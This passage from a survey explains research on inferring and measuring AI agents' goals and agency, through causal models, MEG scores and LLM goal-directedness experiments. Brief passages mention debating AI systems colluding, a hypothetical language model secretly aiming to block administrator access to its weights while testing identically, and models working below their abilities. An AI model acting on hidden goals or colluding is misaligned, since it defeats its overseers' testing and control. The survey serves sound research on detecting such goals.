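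| Task | Gemini 2.0 Flash | OpenAI o3 | LIRAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks, beliefs | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Food trucks, desires | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Astronaut, rewards | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Astronaut, costs | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Maze, usual rules | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Maze, two keys per door | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Maze, reusable keys | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Maze, keys open other colours | 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
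| Maze, two players | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

LIRAS did far better than Gemini, the language model it uses. When Gemini wrote the same descriptions but then answered the questions itself, its correlations on the food truck and astronaut tasks were between −0.08 and 0.20, so it had difficulty with more than reading the scene. The results for o3 were closer to those of LIRAS, which was clearly ahead on the food trucks, the astronaut's rewards and the reusable keys but slightly behind on three of the nine measures.

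These comparisons date quickly. GPT-4o, an older model than o3, had a correlation of −0.03 on beliefs about food trucks, and developers have released much stronger models since o3. LIRAS also had some help, because the instructions listed the possible actions and the system read each picture one grid square at a time.

The same approach works for hidden causes other than goals and beliefs. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 70B writes a new probabilistic program for each story about a sports contest. The program infers how strong the athletes are and how hard they tried. Its answers matched people's judgements better than the answers Llama gave directly, including when other participants had added unexpected details, such as injuries, to the stories.

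### Predicting actions without goals

An observer can sometimes predict an agent's actions without knowing its goal. Jha, Huang and colleagues point out in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) that people often predict others from familiar routines, such as waiting for a green light and then crossing. Their system, ROTE, uses a language model to write many short Python programs that might explain an agent's actions so far. Each program predicts one action at each step. ROTE gives that action probability 1 − ε, divides ε among the other actions, and then weights the programs by Bayes' rule.

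Suppose the mouse has gone right three times, and the candidate programs are "always go right", "always go left" and "alternate, starting with right". With ε = 0.1 and equal priors, their posterior probabilities are 0.90, 0.001 and 0.10. ROTE would predict another move to the right with probability 0.82, without representing cheese.

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world where ten people carried out routines such as patrolling or moving coloured blocks. Another 25 people watched 20 steps of someone's behaviour and predicted the next five. ROTE predicted people's actions about as accurately as these observers did, and more accurately than AutoToM or a language model asked directly. All the language models in this comparison were small, with 8 to 16 billion parameters. Once ROTE has generated its programs, it can run them for many steps with little computation, while the other methods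 that use language models have to generate new text for each prediction.

People were still better than ROTE at predicting some behaviour with a clear goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. ROTE's programs also lost some accuracy when Jha and colleagues moved an agent to a new map, but still outperformed the alternatives. A program that contains only the instruction "go right" would fail if the mouse saw someone move the cheese to the left. A helpful robot also couldn't use it to work out whether to bring the mouse cheese or take it away.

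## What distinguishes an agent from other parts of a causal model

In Wentworth's account, an agent has the type (A → B) → A, where A is an action, B is its result, and A → B is a model of how the action leads to the result. An agent's action depends on this model, whereas an ordinary variable depends on the values of its parents. The account explains why a "go right" program stops predicting the mouse when the cheese moves.

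In Wentworth's example, an investor can put in anything from $0 to $1 and receives a payout that depends on the amount. Suppose the payout is 1.5 times the investment. An investor who wants the largest net gain puts in $1 and gains 50 cents. The investment has no parents in the network, so a network that sets it to $1 fits every observation equally well. The two models differ only if someone changes the payoff, for instance by making the payout $1.50 whatever the investment. The node set to $1 stays there, but the investor now puts in nothing and keeps the whole $1.50.

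The action seems to depend on its own result, but the graph has no loop, because the investor uses a model of the payout and not the payout itself. With M for the model, the equations are

A = f(M)

B = g(A, M, noise)

Every variable in a network depends on M in the sense that M contains its equation. A is special because f uses the equation for B. Wentworth assumes that the investor's model matches reality, but an investor who hasn't heard about the fixed payout will keep putting in $1, just like the simple node.

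### Mechanisms that respond to other mechanisms

Kenton and colleagues turn this idea into a formal definition. They propose that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm would set a different price if its customers became more sensitive to price, whereas a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

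Like Hammond and colleagues' causal games, their mechanised structural causal model gives each ordinary variable V a mechanism variable Ṽ, but it doesn't label any variable as a decision or a utility in advance. The mouse on ice has three mechanism variables:

- D̃ is the decision rule, the probability r of going right.
- X̃ is the probability p that the mouse keeps its footing, normally 0.75.
- Ũ is the probability q that the cheese is on the right, normally 0.9.

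Causal models usually assume that mechanisms are independent, so that changing one leaves the others alone. Altitude affects temperature in the same way in a flat country as in a mountainous one. Agents violate this assumption. For the mouse, the advantage of going right is

EU(right) − EU(left) = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

so the best rule depends on both of the other mechanisms:

| p | q | Advantage of going right | Best direction |
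|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.40 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | −0.40 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | −0.40 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.40 | right |

The mechanised graph therefore has arrows from X̃ and Ũ to D̃. These arrows run in the opposite direction to D → X → U because the mouse chooses based on what will happen later. The clockwork toy goes right in all four rows, so its graph has no arrows between mechanisms.

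A small change in q may not be enough to distinguish the mouse from the toy. If q falls only from 0.9 to 0.8, going right is still best, so a perfectly rational mouse behaves just like the toy. A softmax mouse with β = 5 would change its behavior, but only slightly, going right 82% of the time instead of 88%.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the difference between pre-policy and post-policy interventions with an experimenter who puts a mouse on the ice many times, so that it learns from earlier rounds. A pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism, such as the ice or the cheese's usual location, in every round. Once the mouse has stopped learning, the experimenter infers its decision rule from its choices. A post-policy intervention, such as picking up the mouse, happens in a single later round.

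### What the mouse wants for its own sake

The mouse responds to the ice as well as to the cheese, but it cares about the ice only because of the cheese. To tell these apart, the experimenter can cut a variable off from its causes. A structural mechanism intervention on V changes Ṽ so that V ignores its parents:

P(V | parents of V, do(Ṽ = ṽ)) = P(V | do(Ṽ = ṽ))

For example, the experimenter could flip a coin each round to decide whether the mouse gets cheese, regardless of where it ends up. This removes X's effect on U, and the mouse can learn about the change because it happens in every round.

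An arrow W̃ → Ṽ is terminal if it meets two conditions:

1. Ṽ still responds to W̃ after the experimenter cuts W's children off from W.
2. Ṽ stops responding to W̃ after the experimenter cuts V's children off from V.

The first condition checks that W matters for its own sake, and the second that V adapts because of its effects.

The arrow from X̃ to D̃ fails the first condition. If a coin decides whether the mouse gets cheese, the mouse's position no longer matters, so the mouse has no reason to react when the floor gets more slippery. The arrow from Ũ to D̃ meets both conditions. It meets the first because U has no children, so there is nothing to cut. To test the second, the experimenter carries the mouse to a random square regardless of what it chooses. The choice then has no effect, and the mouse stops responding to where the cheese usually is.

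The second condition also excludes some things that merely react. For example, a magnet could turn a toy mouse towards the cheese's steel dish. If the dish is usually on the left, the toy usually turns left, so its rule responds to Ũ. But even if someone always carried the toy to a random square, it would still turn towards the dish, so the arrow isn't terminal. A real mouse with a strong habit might do the same and also fail the test.

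### Finding decisions by experiment

Kenton and colleagues build two algorithms from these tests. The first discovers the mechanised graph. For each ordered pair of variables, including mechanisms, it holds all the others fixed, changes the first variable, and checks whether the distribution of the second changes. If the distribution changes for at least one setting of the others, the algorithm draws an arrow from the first variable to the second. It then checks which arrows between mechanisms are terminal.

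The second algorithm identifies the agents. For each terminal arrow W̃ → Ṽ, it labels V a decision and W a utility. It labels all remaining variables chance nodes. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them, directly or through other decisions and utilities. The mouse's only terminal arrow runs from Ũ to D̃, so D is a decision, U is a utility and X is a chance node. The result is the influence diagram that a modeller previously had to label by hand. The clockwork toy has no terminal arrows, so its graph stays an ordinary causal Bayesian network.

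The correctness theorem states that the two algorithms together recover the true diagram under five assumptions:

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, with at least one of each, and no connection to another agent's group.
2. Whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms, every agent responds with a rule that maximises its expected utility in every situation.
3. An agent that is indifferent between several rules always picks the same one.
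4. Only decision rules have terminal arrows pointing into them.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way.

The mouse example illustrates the proof. The fifth assumption lets the experimenter stop the mouse from slipping and put the cheese always on the right, then always on the left. The mouse goes right and then left, by the second assumption, which reveals the arrow from Ũ to D̃. When the experimenter cuts X off from D, every rule is equally good, and the mouse has no reason to switch, by the third assumption. The arrow is therefore terminal. The fourth assumption prevents the algorithm from labelling anything else a decision.

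The theorem depends heavily on the fourth assumption, that only decisions adapt because of their effects. This is close to the definition the algorithms are supposed to test. The theorem guarantees that the algorithms find the decisions in a system made up of decisions and passive mechanisms, but it doesn't establish whether every adaptive system is an agent.

The first assumption fails in some realistic cases. If a person and a robot share a goal, the second algorithm assigns all their decisions to one agent. It also misses an agent whose action benefits it only by changing another agent's policy.

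The experiments also become impractical quickly as variables are added. Ten ordinary variables and their ten mechanisms make 20 variables, so testing one pair means holding the other 18 fixed. Even if each has only two settings, there are 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) combinations. Kenton and colleagues note that other discovery algorithms may need fewer experiments.

The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. In one of their examples, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds it, and its readings are either correct or not. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. Removing the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while removing correctness instead makes it the utility. If a modeller leaves the cheese out of the mouse's graph, the algorithms' labels imply that the mouse wants to be on the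 right.

### Thermostats and frozen policies

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder, so the thermostat is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

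The same is true of most policies trained by reinforcement learning. Their weights are frozen after training, so a policy doesn't change if its actions start to have different effects, although training in the new environment would have produced a different policy. The training process is therefore an agent, but the trained policy alone generally isn't. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, since most of a simple agent's goal-directedness often comes from the process that made it. In a later discussion, they extend this to the spinal reflex, which would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. They contrast these cases with "proper agents", such as people, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

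The test can also miss an agent that hasn't learned of the change. Suppose someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse initially gives this a probability of 1%. The mouse now finds the cheese on the right 30% of the time instead of 70%. After each failure, it should multiply its odds that the cheese has moved by a factor of 7/3, and after each success, it should divide them by the same factor. The mouse should switch once it has failed six more times than it has succeeded, which takes 15 rounds on average. An experimenter who stops after five rounds would mistake the mouse for the toy.

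### Agents that want nothing

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) defines agency without fixing a particular standard of rationality. A mechanism is an agent relative to a utility function and a standard of rationality if its response to every setting of the other mechanisms meets that standard. The standard can be exact maximisation or something looser, so a mouse that sometimes makes mistakes can qualify as an agent.

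This definition is too broad. If the utility function gives every outcome the same value, every response is optimal, so even a barometer counts as an agent. Calling it one predicts nothing about its behaviour. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour, given what it observes, differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. The mouse qualifies because it turns left when q falls to 0.1, but the clockwork toy doesn't qualify because its behaviour is the same in every setting.

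The condition excludes fixed mechanisms but not all trivial explanations. The magnetic toy changes its behaviour when the dish moves, so it still qualifies as a non-trivial agent if it is assigned a constant utility. Excluding it requires either a more informative utility function or the second condition for terminal arrows.

### Separating mechanisms from events

All these tests need someone to divide the system into mechanisms and ordinary variables first. In an online discussion with Kenton and colleagues, Ryan Carey objects that a physical system doesn't come with such a division. An ant may fight because it has an internal representation of a threat to its queen, but Carey sees no objective way to decide how accurate the ant's picture of the battle must be to count as such a representation. The reply is that repetition supplies a natural division, as it does for the mouse, because the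 mechanisms are whatever stays the same from one round to the next.

*Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024) develops this answer. It starts with a detailed model of learning, in which each round's action and reward update the policy for the next round. It then summarizes the system after the policy has settled. The summary has an arrow from the reward mechanism to the policy if the policy settled where it did because of how rewards work.

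On this account, agency requires adapting at the right speed. Something that never adapts isn't an agent, and a person who keeps changing their mind is easier to model as part of the environment. Convergence isn't enough, because a process can converge to a value that achieves nothing in particular. Roman Leventov, another critic of the original paper, thinks it is dangerous to assume that policies change slowly. People can change a policy after a single event, and others who know this will take it into account.

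Ånestrand also raises a puzzle about memory. When a person learns a new fact and acts on it, their policy may have changed, or they may be applying an unchanged policy to a new memory. Both descriptions fit the same behaviour, but a mechanism responds only in the first.

### Telling a language model that its world has changed

The puzzle about memory matters for language models, whose weights usually stay fixed while people use them. Retraining is one way to give a model information about a changed mechanism. Developers could train one copy with the cheese usually on the right and another with it usually on the left. If the copies behave differently, the training process has adapted, but this doesn't show what either copy would do if the cheese moved after training.

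Another way is to put the information in the model's context. Suppose the model reads in its prompt that the cheese is now usually on the left, and it goes left. Its weights haven't changed, so if the weights are the mechanism and the prompt is an observation, the model's mechanism hasn't changed. But the experimenter can also define the decision rule as what the model does over many rounds after reading the prompt, and this rule has changed. Kenton and colleagues' treatment of a bandit supports the second definition. In their example, the policy in round two depends on the action and reward in round one, and leaving round one out of the graph produces a direct arrow from the reward mechanism to the policy. Earlier turns of a conversation can serve as round one.

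A prompt may also work like the magnet. The word "left" could make the model more likely to answer "left" whether or not going left achieves anything. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) addresses part of this problem by changing either decisive information in the prompt or an irrelevant cue. Its main score excludes the model's explanations and depends only on whether the final action changes as it should when the decisive information changes, and stays the same when only the irrelevant cue changes.

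The information an agent has must also affect its choice. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that agents in a grid world could act badly even when the relevant information was still available inside them. Editing the text of a model's reasoning strongly changed which action it preferred, while editing an internal representation that predicted how decisive the model would be had much less effect. So an experimenter who finds the cheese's new location in a model's activations can't assume that the model will use it.

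A model with tools can discover a change for itself, as the mouse does. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave language models many tools that could do the same job but differed in reliability. Partway through a session, Ye changed which group of tools was reliable without telling the models, and compared the results with a session in which nothing changed. Some models settled into a fixed routine within a few turns, while others kept varying their choices. Less capable models often didn't call the reliable tools at all, whereas frontier models kept calling them alongside the others. Instructions about how to choose tools changed some models' behaviour considerably. A fixed routine could mean that a model doesn't adapt, or that it never noticed the change.

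An agent can also fail to reach a goal it is pursuing because it lacks the ability, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out. The study therefore tests ability first and then changes the layout of a grid without making the task harder. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) instead changes the goal, by telling models to minimise emissions and later to maximise profit. After a 32-step first phase, GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently followed the new goal fully within ten steps. The other models had the new instruction in their prompt, so a model can adapt slowly even when it has been told about the new goal.

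Some experiments test narrower causal claims. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021), a red and a blue agent move together. Watching them doesn't show which one leads, so an analyst forces the red agent to step left. If the blue agent goes right anyway, it is probably the leader. The intervention changes only one action, so it shows who follows whom but not whether the follower has a reason to follow.

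Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use a test for intention that resembles Wentworth's fixed payout. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing it under a different action would make that action just as good. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he wouldn't have started the fire if he would have been paid anyway, but he didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still have started the fire if the car had been certain to burn anyway. Ward and colleagues apply a behavioural version of this definition to reinforcement learning agents and language models. The behavioural version matches the one based on the agent's beliefs and utilities only if the agent adapts optimally and changes its behaviour only to gain utility.

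These experiments test parts of the definition without running the two discovery algorithms. In the online discussion, a co-author of the original paper says that its main value is conceptual and that what matters most is that the experiments could be done in principle. A fuller test might build on Ye's set-up. After checking that a model follows the reliable tools, an experimenter could make every tool return the same result while still varying which tools the model has reason to think are reliable. An agent that meets the theorem's assumptions would stop responding to the information about reliability. Real models may not, because the theorem requires an agent to break ties the same way every time. In the earlier bandit experiment with two equally good arms, different runs of the same model often stuck to different arms.

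## Degrees of goal-directedness and levels of description

Kenton and colleagues' definition sorts systems into agents and non-agents, and applying it requires an experimenter to change how the world works. Other researchers grade agency by how well they can predict what a system does by assuming it has a goal. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described two ways to predict behaviour. In the physical stance, an observer uses the laws of physics and the system's construction. In the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent and works out what it would do given its beliefs and desires.

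### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice between these stances into a calculation. A device is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An agent has a utility function and usually picks the best action for it. The observer gives each type of description a prior probability of ½ and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

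Each likelihood is an average, over many possible goals and error rates for agents and over many possible rules for devices.

Suppose the mouse can see the cheese, and an observer watches it go left or right ten times. If the mouse is an agent, it heads for the cheese but makes errors at an unknown rate. If it is a device, it goes right with one unknown probability when the cheese is on the right and another when the cheese is on the left. The observer treats all values of these unknowns as equally likely. If the cheese is on the right every time and the mouse always goes right, this behaviour has a probability of 1/11 under both hypotheses, so it doesn't help the observer decide between them.

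Now suppose the cheese is on each side five times and the mouse always goes to it. The agent hypothesis still gives a probability of 1/11, because a single goal accounts for all ten choices. The device hypothesis gives 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36, because under it the mouse's responses to the two sides are independent. The probability that the mouse is an agent rises to 0.77.

Orseau and colleagues tested their method on an object moving through a grid with walls and four balloons. The balloons were the possible goals. The possible devices reacted only to their last move and to whatever was directly in front of them. The middle columns of the table give −log P(behaviour), so the explanation with the lower number is better.

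| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | below 0.001 |
| Turns at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | below 0.001 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 0.999 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | above 0.999 |
| Changes balloons midway | 64.5 | 30.3 | above 0.999 |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

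The object that changed balloons counts as an agent only because the agent hypothesis allowed for occasional changes of goal. Without that allowance, its number would have been 92.1, and the device hypothesis would have explained its behavior better.

The result also depends on which devices the observer considers. If these include every possible program, some will be able to plan, so the observer can describe any agent as a device that combines a planner with the agent's goal. Because the planner has a fixed length, the agent hypothesis can outperform the device hypothesis by only a limited amount, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run. But if agents aren't penalised for the time they spend planning, almost everything may then look like an agent, so they also propose a handicap for agents.

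Some systems, such as thermostats, are borderline under any reasonable prior, because "heat the room when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the target temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is easier to classify as an agent, because describing it as a device takes a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. Kenton and colleagues' test would not classify this network as an agent, because its weights are frozen and it wouldn't adapt to a change in the rules.

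### Scoring a goal against chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better than chance a goal predicts behaviour. For each level of success an agent might achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. The prediction then assumes nothing about the agent beyond its goal and its competence. In a Markov decision process, these are the softmax policies π_β of maximum entropy control. The measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

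MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[Σ_D (log π_β(D | pa_D) − log(1/n_D))]

where π is the system's actual policy, U is the proposed utility, and n_D is the number of options at decision D.

For the mouse on ice, the score depends on how often it goes right:

- If it always goes right, the best prediction has an infinite β and gives that choice a probability of 1. The score is log 1 − log ½ = log 2, or 0.69 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.
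- If it goes right 70% of the time, the best β is 2.1, and the score is 0.7 log(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.5) = 0.08.
- If it goes right half the time, no β predicts better than chance, and the score is 0.

Doubling the utilities leaves the score unchanged, because the best β halves. A mouse that always goes left also scores 0.69, with a β of minus infinity, because assuming it wants to avoid cheese predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues mention that making such scores negative would distinguish the two cases.

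A mouse that goes right from habit scores 0.69 too, as does the clockwork toy. The score can separate habit from desire only if the cheese moves. Suppose the mouse can see the cheese, which is on the right 90% of the time. The scores for two possible goals are then:

| | Wants cheese | Wants to be on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse that goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Mouse that always goes right | 0.37 | 0.69 |

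The habitual mouse still scores 0.37 for wanting cheese because its habit usually leads it there. If the cheese were equally likely to be on either side, the score would be 0.

When the goal is unknown, MEG takes the highest score over a whole class of utility functions. The class can't be too broad, because any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text wouldn't be very informative. They also prove that a policy scores at least as high for an intermediate result as for a later one if the intermediate result d-separates the decision from the later one. In the original graph D → X → U, the mouse therefore scores at least as high for its position as for the cheese. This makes long-term goals easier to detect, because they leave evidence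 in the near future, but MEG can't be used to determine what the mouse wants for its own sake.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. An agent has to cross from one top corner to the other without entering the cliff squares between them, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the cliff. The agent's score for the environment's reward fell from 2.4 when it chose 10% of its actions at random to 0.2 at 50% and 0.01 at 90%. Its score for the best-fitting utility at the same three levels fell from 26.1 to 2.9 and 0.09.

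In another experiment, the agent always acted optimally, and the goal region grew from one square to four. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, then rose to 18.9 with four. An easier goal generally gives less evidence of goal-directedness because more policies would reach it by accident. The score for the best-fitting utility stayed between 32 and 36, since the agent kept heading for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal fit this behavior better. With one square, the best-fitting utility scored 34.3, less than the true reward. The search over utilities probably missed the best one, since it guarantees only a lower bound on the maximum score.

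Each score is a sum over all of an agent's decisions, so an agent that scores 37.8 in CliffWorld isn't necessarily more goal-directed than a mouse that scores 0.69 on its only move.

### How much of their ability language models use

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that measures such as MEG confuse pursuing a goal with being able to reach it. Their example is a mouse searching a maze that contains no cheese. Its MEG is zero however hard it searches, because nothing it does affects whether it gets cheese.

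Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's abilities and resources for a given goal, and score it as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

A weak model can therefore get a full score of 1 by doing its best. For example, one task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, whose heights are random and between 5 and 10 cm. With four blocks to choose from, two random ones make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make 17 cm. If a model measures well enough to reach 16.8 cm but reaches only 16.2 cm, its score is 1.2 / 1.8, or 0.67. (For the mouse without cheese, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so it leaves that case undefined.)

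Everitt and colleagues used four tasks, each with three, four or five blocks:

- *Information gathering* is the two-block tower. Each measurement has a typical error of 10%, and the model can measure as often as it likes.
- *Cognitive effort* gives the model the heights and asks it to divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- *Plan and execute* also requires building these towers, while 20% of actions go wrong at random and irrelevant text from Wikipedia appears 20% of the time.
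- The *combined* task is the same, except that the model has to measure the blocks itself.

The researchers tested each ability separately, for example by asking a model only for the height of one block. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at each full task by a model with those abilities. The eight models came from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and each did every task 30 times for each number of blocks.

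Most models performed worse than their abilities allowed. The gap was smallest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, where it could have been chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building specified towers, but no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers.

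Long conversations can make models less accurate, so Everitt and colleagues also led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, which suggests that conversation length wasn't the main problem. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell short of what its abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is some evidence that the score measures a stable property.

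The method assumes that models try harder on the short tests than on the full tasks. A model that was equally careless on both would seem less able than it is, and so get a high score for goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep answers short or finish quickly, so a model that scores low because it measures too little may be pursuing a different goal.

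They ran these tests in March and April 2025, and developers have since released far more capable models. They also left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often made up the environment's replies. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests a later reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. The model had to reach a goal square in a grid it could see in full. It chose an optimal move every time in empty grids but only 67% of the time in mazes. Rotating or reflecting the grids made no significant difference.

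Irrelevant objects did affect the model. When the grid contained a key but no door, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from games that keys are worth collecting.

They also trained a small network to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 58% of the model's mistaken moves would have been optimal if the real grid had matched that reconstruction. This suggests that many mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue its goal. However, with only four possible moves, some of these matches must be coincidences. Editing the activity at a single layer also didn't reliably change what the model did.

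### A goal that neither part has

All these measures assume that someone has already decided what counts as the system. Kenton and colleagues illustrated a puzzle about this choice with actor-critic, a common reinforcement learning design. The critic's only aim is to predict the reward of each action accurately, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. The whole system seems to seek reward, although neither part does.

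Suppose the mouse on ice is an actor-critic system. The critic learns to predict 0.70 for going right and 0.30 for going left, so the actor goes right. If the cheese is later usually on the left instead, the predictions swap and the actor goes left. A single mouse that wants cheese would do the same.

Jørgensen and colleagues explain this agreement with causal abstraction, which defines when a simple causal model is a faithful summary of a detailed one. The modeller needs two translations, τ from detailed outcomes to simple ones and ω from detailed interventions to simple ones. The summary is faithful if, for every intervention y that ω covers,

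P(τ(V) | do(y)) = P(V\* | do(ω(y)))

where V stands for the detailed model's variables and V\* for the simple model's. Intervening in the detailed model and then summarising must give the same probabilities as summarising and then intervening. In the actor-critic case, the simple model leaves out the critic and has one agent that maximises reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that it passes this test for every change to how actions affect the state and how the state affects reward. For the mouse, these are the ice and the cheese's usual location.

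The summary doesn't cover interventions on the critic, because the simple model has no counterpart to it. If someone froze the critic's predictions and then moved the cheese to the left, the actor would keep going right. The proof also assumes that the critic predicts the reward of both actions correctly. If the critic were judged only on the action taken, it could mispredict the reward of the other action without being penalised, and the actor might then never try the better direction.

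Two agents that share a goal don't necessarily act as one agent. In another of the paper's examples, two agents both get 2 if they both choose option 1, 1 if they both choose option 0, and nothing if their choices differ. Both choosing option 0 is a Nash equilibrium, but a single agent in control of both choices would never choose it. The pair acts as one agent if each chooses as though the other will adapt to its choice.

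Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if the mechanisms of its members never respond to anything. This holds if the summary preserves everything the group observes and every intervention in the simple model corresponds to one in the detailed model. They suggest that results like this could help check for collusion in safety schemes in which AI systems debate each other, since these schemes work only if the debaters don't act as one agent.

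### Five countries and a thousand citizens

People often talk about what a country wants. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated when this is a good approximation, with 1,000 citizens in five countries voting on how much their country should pollute. Each citizen has the utility

aq − bq² − dQ²

where q is their own country's pollution, Q is the world total, and a, b and d vary between citizens. The researchers then reduced many citizens' values of a, as a tax or a campaign might, and computed the new equilibrium among all the voters.

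The simpler model has only five agents, one for each country, with utilities of the same form. A neural network learned from 1,000 such interventions to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in each country's preferences. The researchers tested the predictions on 500 new interventions and compared them with a baseline that always predicts the pre-intervention pollution levels.

| Voting method | Error, countries as agents | Error, baseline | Change in error |
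|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | −95% |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | −89% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | +9% |

Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their utilities, and payments between them make it best to report honestly. The country then picks the pollution level with the highest total utility. A sum of citizens' utilities has the same form as one citizen's utility, so each country is exactly an agent of the assumed kind, and the remaining error comes from the network's training. The result for median voting is more informative because the median vote was not guaranteed to behave like the choice of a single agent.

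In a random dictatorship, a citizen drawn at random makes each decision for the whole country. Each decision is as rational as the citizen who makes it, but the utility being pursued changes from one decision to the next, so a model that gives the country one fixed utility predicts its decisions badly.

The baseline is easy to beat because it ignores the interventions. A neural network that predicted pollution directly from citizens' preferences, without treating countries as agents, might do as well. The simulation therefore shows that a model that treats countries as agents can predict accurately, but not that its accuracy comes from assuming agency.

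### Whether agency depends on the observer

Each result in this section depends partly on what the observer chose: the prior over devices, the set of possible utilities, the tests of ability, or the boundary between one agent and many. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that each property earlier philosophers considered essential to agency depends on a reference frame, and conclude that any measurement of agency must be relative to one.

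Rajcic and Søgaard go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. One of their arguments is that a goal can be described at many levels of detail, with no natural place to stop. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, just the protein in it, or relief from hunger. Another is that single-agent influence diagrams treat all other agents as part of a random environment. If two mice race for the same cheese, each has to predict the other's predictions, and the computation quickly becomes impractical.

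The usual reply accepts that agency is relative to a description but holds that some descriptions are better than others. In Dennett's view, we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it, and predictions can fail. In the earlier table, the observer chooses whether to ask about cheese or about being on the right, but can't give the habitual mouse a score of 0.69 for wanting cheese. Similarly, a random dictatorship doesn't behave like a single agent even if an observer describes it as one.

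A goal-directedness score depends on the variables a researcher chooses, much as speed depends on a reference frame. Physicists can measure speed without difficulty because they have a formula for converting it from one frame to another. No such formula converts a mouse's score for wanting cheese into its score for wanting protein, so researchers who choose different variables may have no way to compare their results.

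Predictive success also can't distinguish between goals that have predicted the same behaviour so far. Rajcic and Søgaard's example from AI safety is a language model with the goal of stopping people from getting administrator access to its weights. If nobody tries to get access during testing, a model with this goal and one without it could behave identically and get the same scores.

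## Reading an agent's incentives off a diagram

The developers of a system choose its training objective and inputs, and they often know roughly how its outputs affect the world. Before training the system, they can draw these facts as an influence diagram and work out which variables an optimal agent would respond to and which it would gain by changing. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives exact tests for this, using causal influence diagrams, which are influence diagrams whose arrows stand for cause and effect.

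### Four concepts and their tests

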